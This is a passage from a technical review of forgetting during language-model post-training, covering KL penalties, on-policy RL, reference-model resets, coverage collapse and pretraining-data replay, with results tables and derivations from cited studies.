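These experiments do not explain why behaviour on new prompts is linked to the retention of old skills, or establish whether the link holds in frontier models. Models that moved less on the new task forgot less, but the experiments do not show that adding a penalty to reinforcement learning would have reduced forgetting further.

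### Removing the penalty

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) tested the penalty directly. Unlike imitation training, GRPO usually samples from the current model, includes a KL penalty, and weights each answer by an "advantage", meaning how much better it scored than other answers to the same prompt. The researchers varied these three features separately in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

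They trained each model on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety datasets. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the other tests, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older on-policy algorithm that does not use GRPO's advantage estimate.

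| Model and method | Countdown: gain / drop | Knowledge: gain / drop | Instructions: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
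| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

The GRPO runs in the table used a penalty coefficient of 0.05. When Chen and colleagues set it to zero, the balance of gain and drop stayed about the same for every model and task, except for the Llama models trained on instructions. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. By elimination, the main protection was sampling from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by comparing other methods. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO, while a method that also learned from wrong answers, but took them from another model, behaved like imitation training.

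The contrast was starkest in conversation. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B had a 41.6 percent win rate against GPT-4 on a benchmark of open-ended requests. The rate fell to zero after imitation training on Countdown but was 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the same task.

The samples can be somewhat out of date. The model forgot little or nothing when it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data and imitated the correct ones, but it still forgot a lot when it generated answers only once, before training began.

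That last result complicates the argument of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the starting model are, in theory, samples from the nearest always-correct model, so imitating them should be about as safe as training can get. Yet a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points elsewhere, and its KL divergence from the starting model was also large, at 39.3. One likely reason is that the researchers generated only five answers per prompt, too few to represent the whole distribution. The result is still consistent with a link between divergence and forgetting, but it shows that training on data close to the starting model's distribution does not guarantee that the model stays close to it.

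Other results weaken the link. Across models, methods and tasks, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a linear fit explains about 27 percent of the variation. Pooling different tasks may account for some of the weakness, but even within a single task, greater divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. The same Llama model diverged further when it imitated a larger model's answers on general knowledge (48.4) but lost less (28.9 points).

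Two further papers checked in passing whether divergence is linked to forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that greater divergence clearly accompanied forgetting under evolution strategies, which try out random changes to the weights, but found no association under GRPO.

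### What the theory explains

A simplified model helps explain why on-policy training causes little forgetting. Chen and colleagues represented the desired behaviour as two bell curves on a line, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They treated imitation training as minimising the forward KL from the desired distribution to the model, and reinforcement learning as minimising the reverse KL. By the usual rule of thumb, minimising the forward KL should cause less forgetting.

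The rule held when the model was a single bell curve. By the time the model had learned the new task, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under imitation and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result reversed when the model had two curves, which is closer to a language model's many behaviours. The old overlap fell by 0.12 under imitation, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve towards the new task and left the first largely intact. As the researchers moved the new task further away, reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting too.

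*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* turns this picture into theorems. Let w be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour, and suppose that old and new answers never overlap. The loss from imitating new examples alone is ln[1/(1 − w)] plus a term that does not depend on w. It is smallest at w = 0, so training drives out the old behaviour even if the model already represents it perfectly. Under the reverse KL, the part that depends on the shares is

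w · ln(w/a) + (1 − w) · ln[(1 − w)/(1 − a)]

where a is the share of old behaviour in the target distribution. This is smallest at w = a, so the old behaviour keeps its place. If the curves do overlap, reverse-KL training can also shift the old curve itself, but the bound on this pull contains the factor exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the old and new curves in standard deviations. The factor is 0.14 at a distance of 4 and 0.0003 at a distance of 8.

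The old behaviour survives here because the target already includes it. A reward for the new task does not supply such a target on its own. A KL penalty can supply one through the reference model, but only if the penalty is strong enough. The paper shows this for TTT-Discover, which trains a model while the model searches for the solution to one hard problem. If the penalty is too weak, training can replace the old behaviour entirely with one that earns a higher reward.

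The theory also leaves out prompts and shared weights, both features of real language models. Without prompts, making new behaviour more likely makes old behaviour less likely, whereas a language model can answer chemistry questions one way and personal questions another. The theory's two curves also have separate parameters, so it cannot represent interference between tasks that use the same weights.

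### Five tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this kind of interference in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* and argue that earlier tests made reinforcement learning look safer than it is. For example, one earlier study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so the model's pretraining data may have included similar material.

The MRCL benchmark uses datasets released between May and October 2025. Its five tasks involve medical images, grid mazes, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The researchers favoured tasks on which a model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability before it was trained on them. They trained Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text, on the five tasks in that order and retested it on the earlier ones after each stage.

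The table gives average accuracy across the five tasks, measured on each task just after training on it and again on all of them at the end. GSPO is a newer method related to GRPO and has no KL penalty, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

| Method | 2B: just learned / end | 4B: just learned / end | 8B: just learned / end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation training | 57.5 / 35.3 | 62.8 / 40.3 | 62.6 / 42.6 |
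| GRPO, no penalty | 55.9 / 44.3 | 59.3 / 48.5 | 66.1 / 56.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 48.8 / 42.3 | 58.7 / 52.2 | not tested |
| GSPO | 64.7 / 49.9 | 70.1 / 55.9 | 69.4 / 55.6 |
| CPO | 65.3 / 53.8 | 69.7 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than imitation training, but still a great deal. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 86 percent of mazes just after GSPO training on them, but only 43 percent at the end. Its average score on eleven outside benchmarks also fell, from 59.5 before any of this training to 53.1 after GRPO and 50.9 after GSPO, although a few mathematics scores rose.

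Luo and colleagues' results show less forgetting with the KL penalty, although they conclude that it fails to reduce forgetting and makes new tasks harder to learn. With the penalty, average accuracy fell by 6.5 points between learning a task and the end of training at both model sizes tested. Without it, accuracy fell by 11.6 points for the smaller model and 10.9 for the larger. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty also finished 3.7 points ahead of the one trained without it.

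At 2 billion parameters the benefit is doubtful, because the penalised model had learned less. It reached 26 percent on mazes, against 55 percent without the penalty. By the end it had kept about a sixth of its maze accuracy, while the unpenalised model had kept nearly a third of its own. The penalty seems to have given some protection, but inconsistently, and it sometimes made the model learn much less from new tasks.

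### A bound that needs old prompts

Luo and colleagues explain the weak protection by the prompts on which the penalty operates. GRPO penalises KL(new‖old) on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting depends on how far the model has moved on prompts from earlier tasks. They prove that

|η(π̃) − η(π)| ≤ B · √(H · D̄ / 2)

Here π̃ is the model at the end of an earlier task and π is the current model. η is a model's average reward on the earlier task, so the left side is the change in performance. B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards for answers to the same prompt, and H is the maximum answer length in tokens. D̄ is the average KL(π̃‖π) per token, measured on the earlier model's answers to the earlier task's prompts.

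The proof has three steps. The two models' average rewards can differ by at most B times their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The KL divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, or H · D̄.

The guarantee is useful only when drift is very small. If the reward is 0 or 1, guaranteeing that accuracy falls by no more than 10 points requires a KL divergence of at most 0.02 nats over the whole answer. For an answer at these experiments' limit of 2,048 tokens, that is about 0.00001 nats per token. Above 2 nats per answer, the bound guarantees nothing. A large divergence also doesn't imply lost accuracy, since a model can drift a long way by expressing the same correct answers in different words.

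The proof holds for any bounded reward, so the same inequality would cover a score for honesty or for appropriate refusals if a developer could keep the divergence small enough on the relevant prompts. Those prompts are hard to choose, because character shows in situations that nobody listed in advance. Similarly, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a predictor on the new task because a foundation model has too many earlier tasks to measure.

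A developer who has kept old data can apply the right penalty directly, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) does by measuring forward KL on replayed text. CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) tries to approximate that penalty without old data. After each task, it adds the weights that moved most to a protected set. These are the top 2.5 percent in each weight matrix for the two larger model sizes and the top 10 percent for the smallest. In later tasks, it penalises the total absolute movement of the protected weights from their values at the end of the previous task. The justification is that the model's answers on a task are probably most sensitive, as measured by Fisher information, to the weights that moved a lot while it learned that task.

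CPO removed most of the forgetting at 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter model still solved 74 percent of mazes at the end. Its average on the outside benchmarks rose to 64.3, above the original model's 59.5. Divergence on earlier tasks' prompts, the quantity in the bound, was also much lower under CPO than under GSPO.

The choice of which weights to protect mattered. Protecting a random set of the same size left final accuracy at 56.2 percent, almost the same as GSPO's 55.9. The form of the penalty also mattered. Penalising the squared movement of the weights gave 57.4 percent, because squaring makes the penalty on a small change almost zero, and many small changes added up.

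CPO was much weaker in the smallest model, where accuracy still fell by 11.5 points. Results from five tasks are also weak evidence about open-ended learning. If each task protected a different 2.5 percent of the weights, all of them would be protected after forty tasks. Because CPO measures movement from the end of the previous task, the protected weights can still drift from their original values over a long series of tasks.

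### Which claims conflict

*RL's Razor* attributes the retention of old skills to the small divergence that on-policy training produces by itself, and the reinforcement learning in its main experiments used no KL penalty. This is compatible with the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that removing the penalty usually changes little. The two papers appear to conflict because Luo and colleagues misread *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the penalty.

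Studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning causes forgetting largely because their settings differ. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* trained each model on one new task and tested long-established skills. MRCL trains on five unfamiliar tasks in a row, and its biggest losses are in skills the model had only just acquired. Unfamiliar tasks also require the model to diverge further from its starting policy. A model that succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts must diverge by at least ln(1/p) nats on average to become always right. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL solved about 21 percent of mazes when it reasoned step by step, which implies a divergence of at least 1.6 nats. A task it already solved 80 percent of the time might need only 0.22 nats.

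However, distance cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 8B gained 60 points on Countdown through reinforcement learning and lost nothing elsewhere. Learning tasks in sequence does not always cause forgetting either. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in robot-control models that learned one task after another by reinforcement learning. Removing any one of three features of the set-up, including on-policy training, brought forgetting back.

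The main dispute is how well divergence on the new task predicts forgetting. It predicts forgetting very well in the toy problem and fairly well in one small language model, but poorly or not at all in several later tests. A developer who monitored only this divergence could therefore miss serious forgetting.

The evidence on the explicit penalty is too thin to support confident claims on either side. *Retaining by Doing* compared two values of β on single text tasks, and MRCL compared two on image tasks at two model sizes. These experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters and scored answers automatically, whereas a deployed model would learn from users' approval, which is a much less reliable guide. MRCL's sequence of tasks is the closest match to continual learning, and reinforcement learning did not prevent enough forgetting there without additional protection.

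## What happens when the reference model is replaced

In most reinforcement learning runs, the reference model is a snapshot that developers take after imitation training and before any reinforcement learning, according to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026). Some developers also do a reference reset, replacing the reference partway through training with a recent version of the model itself. The measured divergence drops to zero, and the penalty then applies to divergence from the new reference. This can take the reference still further from the base model.

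### Ten small rounds and one large one

The best model under a reverse KL penalty is the reference with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. Suppose a developer trains to that optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward. The second round applies the same factor again, so after m rounds

π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(m · r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference and ∝ means "equal after rescaling". Since m/β is the same as 1/(β/m), this is exactly the model that one round would produce against the original reference with a penalty of β/m.

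In the earlier two-answer example, the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.99 and answer B 0.01, and the reward is 1 for B and 0 for A. One round of training at β = 1 hardly changes the model. After ten rounds at the same β, with the reference reset after each, the model almost always answers B.

| Round | Probability of B | KL from the current reference | KL from the original reference |
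|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.06 nats | 0.33 nats |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.12 nats | 2.1 nats |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.05 nats | 3.9 nats |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.003 nats | 4.6 nats |

The ten steps add up to only 0.49 nats, yet the final model is 4.6 nats from the original. This is possible because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. A developer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would never see a value above 0.12 nats, and would see it fall after the fifth round.

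The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum, that the network can represent that optimum, and that β and the reward stay the same, but real rounds stop early. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured the difference by training Qwen3.5-9B for eight rounds on two small planning tasks, choosing the next safety test to run and choosing the next step in a physics problem. They refreshed the reference between rounds and used a β of 0.375, so the rule gives an equivalent penalty of 0.047 against the original model. The probabilities they observed matched penalties about 3.0 and 3.5 times as large, which means eight real rounds moved the model about as far as two or three rounds that reached the optimum. After they adjusted for this slower pace, the formula predicted the changes in individual probabilities fairly well, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.89.

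A model that learns after deployment will also meet different rewards in different rounds. The exponent then contains their sum:

π_m(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp([r₁(y) + … + r_m(y)]/β)

With a fixed reference, only the latest reward would appear in the formula, and training would pull the model away from what it learned from earlier rewards. Resetting the reference preserves that learning, which makes resets attractive for continual learning, but it also preserves the effects of errors in the earlier rewards. In the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty, each round's posterior becomes the next round's prior. Errors that vary from round to round partly cancel out, but a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

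Side effects can become permanent in the same way. If training on chemistry changes how a model comforts a grieving user, a reset copies the change into the reference. A later penalty on such conversations would preserve the changed behaviour.

### Why developers reset, and how often

Developers usually turn to resets because a fixed reference seems to stop a model from improving. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test in which Skywork-OR1's developers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under a KL penalty. The divergence soon fell almost to zero, and scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, levelled off. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *VIMPO*. When they raised β together with the weight on another part of their objective, a 4-billion-parameter model improved quickly for about 50 steps and then stalled. They suggest updating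 the reference periodically as one remedy.

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA give the most detailed account of resets. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction-following. Their starting model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1, so even their first reference was far from a base model. Although they set β at only 0.0001, they found that the KL term could come to dominate the training objective as the run went on, making updates progressively smaller.

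One possible reason such a small penalty could dominate is the way the training program estimates the divergence. For each token, it computes the ratio of the reference's probability to the new model's, then subtracts the ratio's logarithm and 1. If the reference gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the new model gives it 0.00001, the estimate is about 50,000. Multiplied by 0.0001, that still contributes 5 to the objective, while the advantage, the reward signal it competes with, is typically around 1. The new model rarely produces such tokens, but a batch of millions of tokens can contain some.

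Liu and colleagues replaced the reference model when scores on validation problems fell sharply or stopped rising. At each reset they also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that shape each update. The first of their eight runs became unstable at the end, and when they extended it without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset and continued with the same settings, scores kept rising. In later runs they added new data, penalised answers that failed to stop, sampled more answers per problem and doubled the permitted answer length.

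By the end of training, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put answers in the requested format, which the starting model had consistently failed to do. These gains resulted from the whole training recipe, and how much the resets contributed is unknown. The comparison between extending and resetting the first run is the closest to a direct test, but it can't separate the effect of replacing the reference model from the effect of clearing the optimizer.

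*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) has a similar limitation, because it tested a reset and a KL penalty only by removing them together. It taught models to reason in a new language by gradually raising that language's share of their reasoning, and it introduced the reset and the penalty late in training, when the required share became large. Performance fell substantially without them.

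*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a β of 0.001, replacing the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. The company explains that a model can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run.

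R1-Zero is a rare case in which reinforcement learning began directly from a base model, so its reference was the pretrained prior, but only for the first 400 steps, about 4 percent of the run. After that, the penalty measured distance from models that reinforcement learning had already changed. R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. When DeepSeek built the more readable R1, it kept the same β and the same 400-step schedule in the first stage of reinforcement learning. To fix the language problems, it first trained the model on thousands of conversational examples and then added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

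### Coverage collapse

The NVIDIA and DeepSeek teams arrived at resets through practice. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why resets might help. The explanation is based on coverage, measured by the average number of tries a model needs to produce a best-scoring answer. A base model that succeeds once in six tries has a value of 6, and lower values are better.

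They prove that REINFORCE, the simple on-policy algorithm used in the forgetting experiments above, can start from a model with a value of 6 or less and make the best answer extremely rare while the average reward rises at every step. They call this coverage collapse. It can happen even when the algorithm computes its updates exactly, so sampling noise isn't the cause.

Suppose that the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20 percent, a decent answer has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60 percent, and the remaining 20 percent is spread thinly over many worthless answers. The average reward is 0.74. In a simple model with one adjustable score per answer, REINFORCE changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its reward minus the average, (reward − 0.74). The best answer's score therefore rises by 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the decent answer's by 0.6 × 0.16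 = 0.096, up to the same constant factor. The decent answer gains more because the model produces it three times as often. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the best answer is slightly less likely than before, although the average reward has gone up. If this continues, the model can end up giving the decent answer nearly every time and hardly ever sampling the better one, which leaves it with almost nothing to learn from.

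A strong KL penalty towards the base model can prevent this, since the base model gives the best answer fairly often, but it also prevents large improvements. Huang and colleagues show that to come within a small amount ε of the maximum reward, a developer must reduce β roughly in proportion to ε. If β is 0.01, an answer that has become 22,000 times rarer than under the base model receives a reward bonus of only 0.1. In their construction, the penalty has a substantial effect only after coverage has collapsed.

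Resets remove the need for a weak penalty. Each round can use a large β, which keeps the model close to the latest reference and makes the round easy to solve. The small gains accumulate over rounds. If the model solves every round accurately enough, its shortfall from the maximum reward after T rounds is at most β · ln(2C)/T, where C is the base model's coverage value. With C = 6 and β = 1, 249 rounds bring it within 0.01 of the maximum. On at least 80 percent of prompts, its chance of giving a best answer also never falls below half the base model's.

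For those 249 rounds, "accurately enough" means that each round must end within about six billionths of a nat of its ideal result. This is a worst-case requirement, and real training may tolerate much larger errors, but Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps between batches of new answers. Their full guarantees also cover only a simplified model in which training adjusts a single layer of weights on top of frozen pretrained features. Huang and colleagues treat each answer as one unit, although a language model produces it as a long sequence of tokens, and they don't cover agents that act over many turns.

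The theory also takes the reward as given. Coverage counts only the answers that score highest, so a model can preserve it while losing everything else the base model did. In the two-answer example, ten rounds of resets improve coverage from 100 tries to about 1, and answer A almost disappears. If A were a way of speaking that people valued but the reward did not measure, its loss would still count as success under the theory.

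### Resets compared with a weaker penalty

If ten rounds at β have the same optimum as one round at β/10, a developer could keep the same reference and weaken the penalty instead. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether this works as well as replacing the reference. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a larger reward model, instead of people, to judge the summaries. The table shows how often that judge preferred the trained model's summary to one written by a person.

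| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On Pythia 1B, no constant penalty matched the resets. The researchers then kept the original reference and reduced β to β/i in stage i, which gave each stage the same ideal optimum as the corresponding round of resets. This did better than a constant penalty but still fell short of the resets. Where real training ends up therefore depends on the route as well as the ideal optimum. With resets, the penalty keeps the model near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas a weakening penalty towards the original reference does not.

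These results fit the idea that resets help by allowing a stronger penalty at each step. For Pythia 1B, the researchers searched β from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. However, they prefer the explanation that resets let each round begin from a more reliable place, because late in the previous round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the model's answers. They doubt NVIDIA's explanation that resets mainly stop the KL term from dominating, because a smaller β should then have worked equally well. But they trained with a learned reward model, while NVIDIA used automatic checks, so each explanation may be right in its own setting.

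Resets did not have this advantage in every setting. On a broader set of instructions, they beat an ordinary KL penalty by half a point at the smallest of three model sizes, but lost by half a point and 3.6 points at the other two. They made little consistent difference to DPO, a method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Resets also needed many more gradient steps.

### Limiting each step and limiting the total

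A penalty towards a fixed reference model penalizes the model's total distance from one starting point. If the reference is reset to the current model, the penalty applies only to the distance moved since the reset. The difference may be small over a single short run, but it grows with every round.

Repeatedly replacing the reference could change a model's character. Suppose CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant whose users push back against refusals, refuses a certain kind of borderline request 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that user feedback rewards compliance 0.2 more than refusal on average, and that β is 1. With a fixed reference, the refusal rate settles at 88 percent. If the developer trains to the optimum each month and then resets the reference, the rate falls to 45 percent within a year, even though the KL divergence from the current reference never exceeds about 0.005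 nats in any month.

A moving-average reference changes more gradually than one that is reset, because each update moves it only a small fraction of the way towards the latest model. If the average is over log probabilities and the fraction is one tenth, each update in the two-answer example moves the reference a tenth as far as a reset would, so the model needs 90 updates to get as far as nine resets would take it. Averaging reduces the effect of a brief bad stretch of training, but it only delays the drift. After 90 updates, the original model's share in the average is below one in ten thousand.

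The drift has a limit only if part of the penalty always applies to divergence from the original model. A developer could put a fraction λ of the penalty on that divergence and the rest on divergence from the latest reference. The model then stops changing when it reaches the optimum for a single penalty of λβ against the original. With β = 1 and λ = 0.1, B's probability in the example levels off at about 0.996, however many rounds follow. This keeps each step small and caps the total drift, but a cap loose enough to allow a large improvement also allows a large change in anything else that happens to increase the reward.

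Resetting the reference model also goes against the advice of Cohen and colleagues to limit total divergence from a model of human behaviour. After each reset, KL divergence is measured from the new reference model, which may already be as far from the previous one as the limit allowed.

A developer who replaces the reference in the training objective can still keep the original. Storing a copy costs little, and comparing it with the current model from time to time would show the accumulated change that the penalty no longer measures. In CodeBot's case, the comparison after a year would show about 0.63 nats on borderline requests, but only if the test included such requests.

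## Rehearsing pretraining data

A KL penalty limits drift only on the prompts used in the new training. Replay brings old material back into training, so that old prompts count too. The training program adds a second loss to the first:

L = L_new + λ · L_replay

L_new is the model's error on the new material, L_replay is a loss on old text, and λ sets how much the old text counts. For a language model, the usual loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

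Each passage of old text serves as many prompts, because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the replay data includes a letter of condolence, L_replay measures how well the model predicts every token of that letter, even if all the new training data is about chemistry. If a chemistry update makes those predictions worse, L_replay rises and later updates counteract the change. Replay therefore constrains the model on old prompts, where the bound on forgetting requires divergence to stay small.

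### Predicting the old text or matching the old model

The replay loss has two common forms. The first is the pretraining loss, computed again on the old text. The second is the forward KL from the next-token probabilities of a frozen copy of the earlier model to those of the current model, computed on the same text.

Suppose the old model gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 after the words "she put the kettle on and made some", and the replayed document continues with "coffee". Even if the current model still matches the old one, the prediction loss raises the score of "coffee" in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and lowers that of "tea" by the same amount. The KL loss changes each score in proportion to the gap between the two models' probabilities, which is zero until the current model drifts.

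If the old model wrote the documents, "tea" follows 80 percent of the time and "coffee" 20 percent, so the adjustments from the prediction loss cancel out on average. *Forgetting in Language Models* shows that the prediction loss and the KL loss then have the same expected gradient, because the average of −ln p_new(x) over the old model's samples equals KL(old‖new) plus a constant. The prediction loss is only noisier. But if the documents come from elsewhere and "coffee" follows 60 percent of the time, the prediction loss trains the model toward 60 percent, while the KL loss keeps it at 20 percent.

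*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difference in terms of weights. Pretraining has already brought the loss on a model's own pretraining text close to a minimum, so a small change Δ in the weights raises that loss by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information. Replaying that text therefore pulls the model back toward its old weights, most strongly in the directions that most affect its predictions. With a substitute corpus, the formula gains a term proportional to Δ, so the model can lower its replay loss by moving away from the old weights to fit the substitute.

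### Pretraining gradients in InstructGPT

Researchers have rehearsed old examples to slow forgetting in neural networks since the 1990s. OpenAI combined the idea with reinforcement learning from human feedback in InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty lowered the model's scores on several public language benchmarks. The researchers then maximised

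E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref) + γ · E[ln π(x)]

where the last average is over pretraining documents and γ sets its weight. The extra term reduced the losses on every dataset and lifted the model above GPT-3, its base model, on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuADv2. Human raters liked the answers about as much with the term as without it.

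The researchers also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of replay. With a suitable γ, replay reversed the losses on the two reading tests and reduced reward only slightly. Raising β instead reduced reward a lot and never fully restored the scores. The results were similar when GPT-3 itself was the reference model. The penalty presumably fell short because it measured divergence only on the kinds of prompt that customers sent.

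Alibaba's Qwen team later used the same mixture and found it hard to balance. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the method needed far more pretraining data than reinforcement learning data. Too large a weight on the pretraining data kept the model from learning the behaviour that the reward model scored highly, and too small a weight had little effect. The team also found the KL penalty sufficient on benchmarks outside mathematics and code, including reading comprehension, where OpenAI had found it insufficient. The advantage of replay over a penalty may therefore depend on the reward model.

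### How much old text is enough

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) measured how little pretraining text must be mixed into the new text to prevent forgetting. They pretrained five models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then trained each on 12 kinds of text, including company emails, legal documents and mathematics problems. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of pretraining text from zero to 5 percent. They conclude that 1 percent is enough to prevent forgetting and barely affects how well the model learns the new text.

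Their measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on held-out pretraining text, which they fitted with

rise in loss = A · D^b / [(1 + B·p) · N]^a + E

Here D is the number of new tokens, N is the number of parameters, p is the pretraining share, and the other letters are constants that differ between kinds of text. With the fitted constants, going from no replay to 1 percent divides the first term by about 28 for mathematics problems, by only about 2 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining text, and by between 2.4 and 9 for the other ten kinds of text. So following the 1 percent rule usually removes most of the forgetting, but not all. The constant E, about 0.05 nats, remains even if all the text is old, because training resumes with larger updates than those that ended pretraining.

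A small share of old text is enough only if it comes from a varied supply. A typical run needed only about 600,000 tokens of old text, but when the researchers restricted the supply, long runs repeated the same passages until the model overfitted them, and its loss on other pretraining text rose.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* analyses a two-curve model in which imitation training ends with a share of old behaviour exactly equal to the share of replay. This result makes 1 percent replay look far too little, because it would leave only a 1 percent share of old behaviour. Real language models probably do better because they can respond differently to different prompts, which the two-curve model leaves out.

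Bethune and colleagues used small models and short runs. *EvoLM* (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on up to 50 billion further tokens. It found that the model's general abilities declined gradually and that including a small amount of pretraining data reduced the decline. Thede and colleagues used larger models and runs of about 12 billion tokens. The table shows their results for training on German text. The first number is the rise in loss on general text, in nats per token, and the second is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, across tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

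| Replay share | Qwen3.5 9B: loss / accuracy | Nemotron 12B: loss / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 / 10.8 | 0.407 / 9.6 |
| 17% | 0.035 / 5.2 | 0.122 / 6.7 |
| 32% | 0.019 / 3.9 | 0.077 / 4.9 |
| 65% | 0.007 / 2.9 | 0.051 / 2.9 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.028 / 6.1 | 0.073 / 5.0 |

A rise in loss of 0.420 nats means that the model gives the actual next token about a third less probability than before, on a geometric average. In Qwen, 17 percent replay removed 92 percent of that rise but restored only about half of the lost accuracy. Thede and colleagues link this mismatch to the replay text, which was NVIDIA's pretraining data for Nemotron and so only a substitute for Qwen's own. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same share of replay removed 70 percent of the rise in loss but only 30 percent of the drop in accuracy in Nemotron, whose own pretraining data was being replayed.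 Loss on old text evidently overstates how much a model has kept.

More replay also reduces new learning. At 65 percent replay, Qwen's improvement on German text was about a fifth smaller than without replay.

The last row of the table is the researchers' own method, which sets the share of replay during training. For each batch, it draws twice as many passages as it needs, about half of them old, and keeps those with the highest scores. An old passage's score is how far the current model's loss exceeds the original model's, and a German passage's score is how far the loss exceeds that of a model already specialised in German. Replay starts near zero, since the model has not yet forgotten anything, and averages 16 percent for Qwen and 24 percent for Nemotron. In the Nemotron run, the kinds of text that the model forgot most were replayed up to 2.1 times as often as their share of the replay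 pool would predict. Thede and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-parameter model on the batches that a 4-billion-parameter model had selected, which gave results close to those of 32 percent replay. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between rows are weak evidence.

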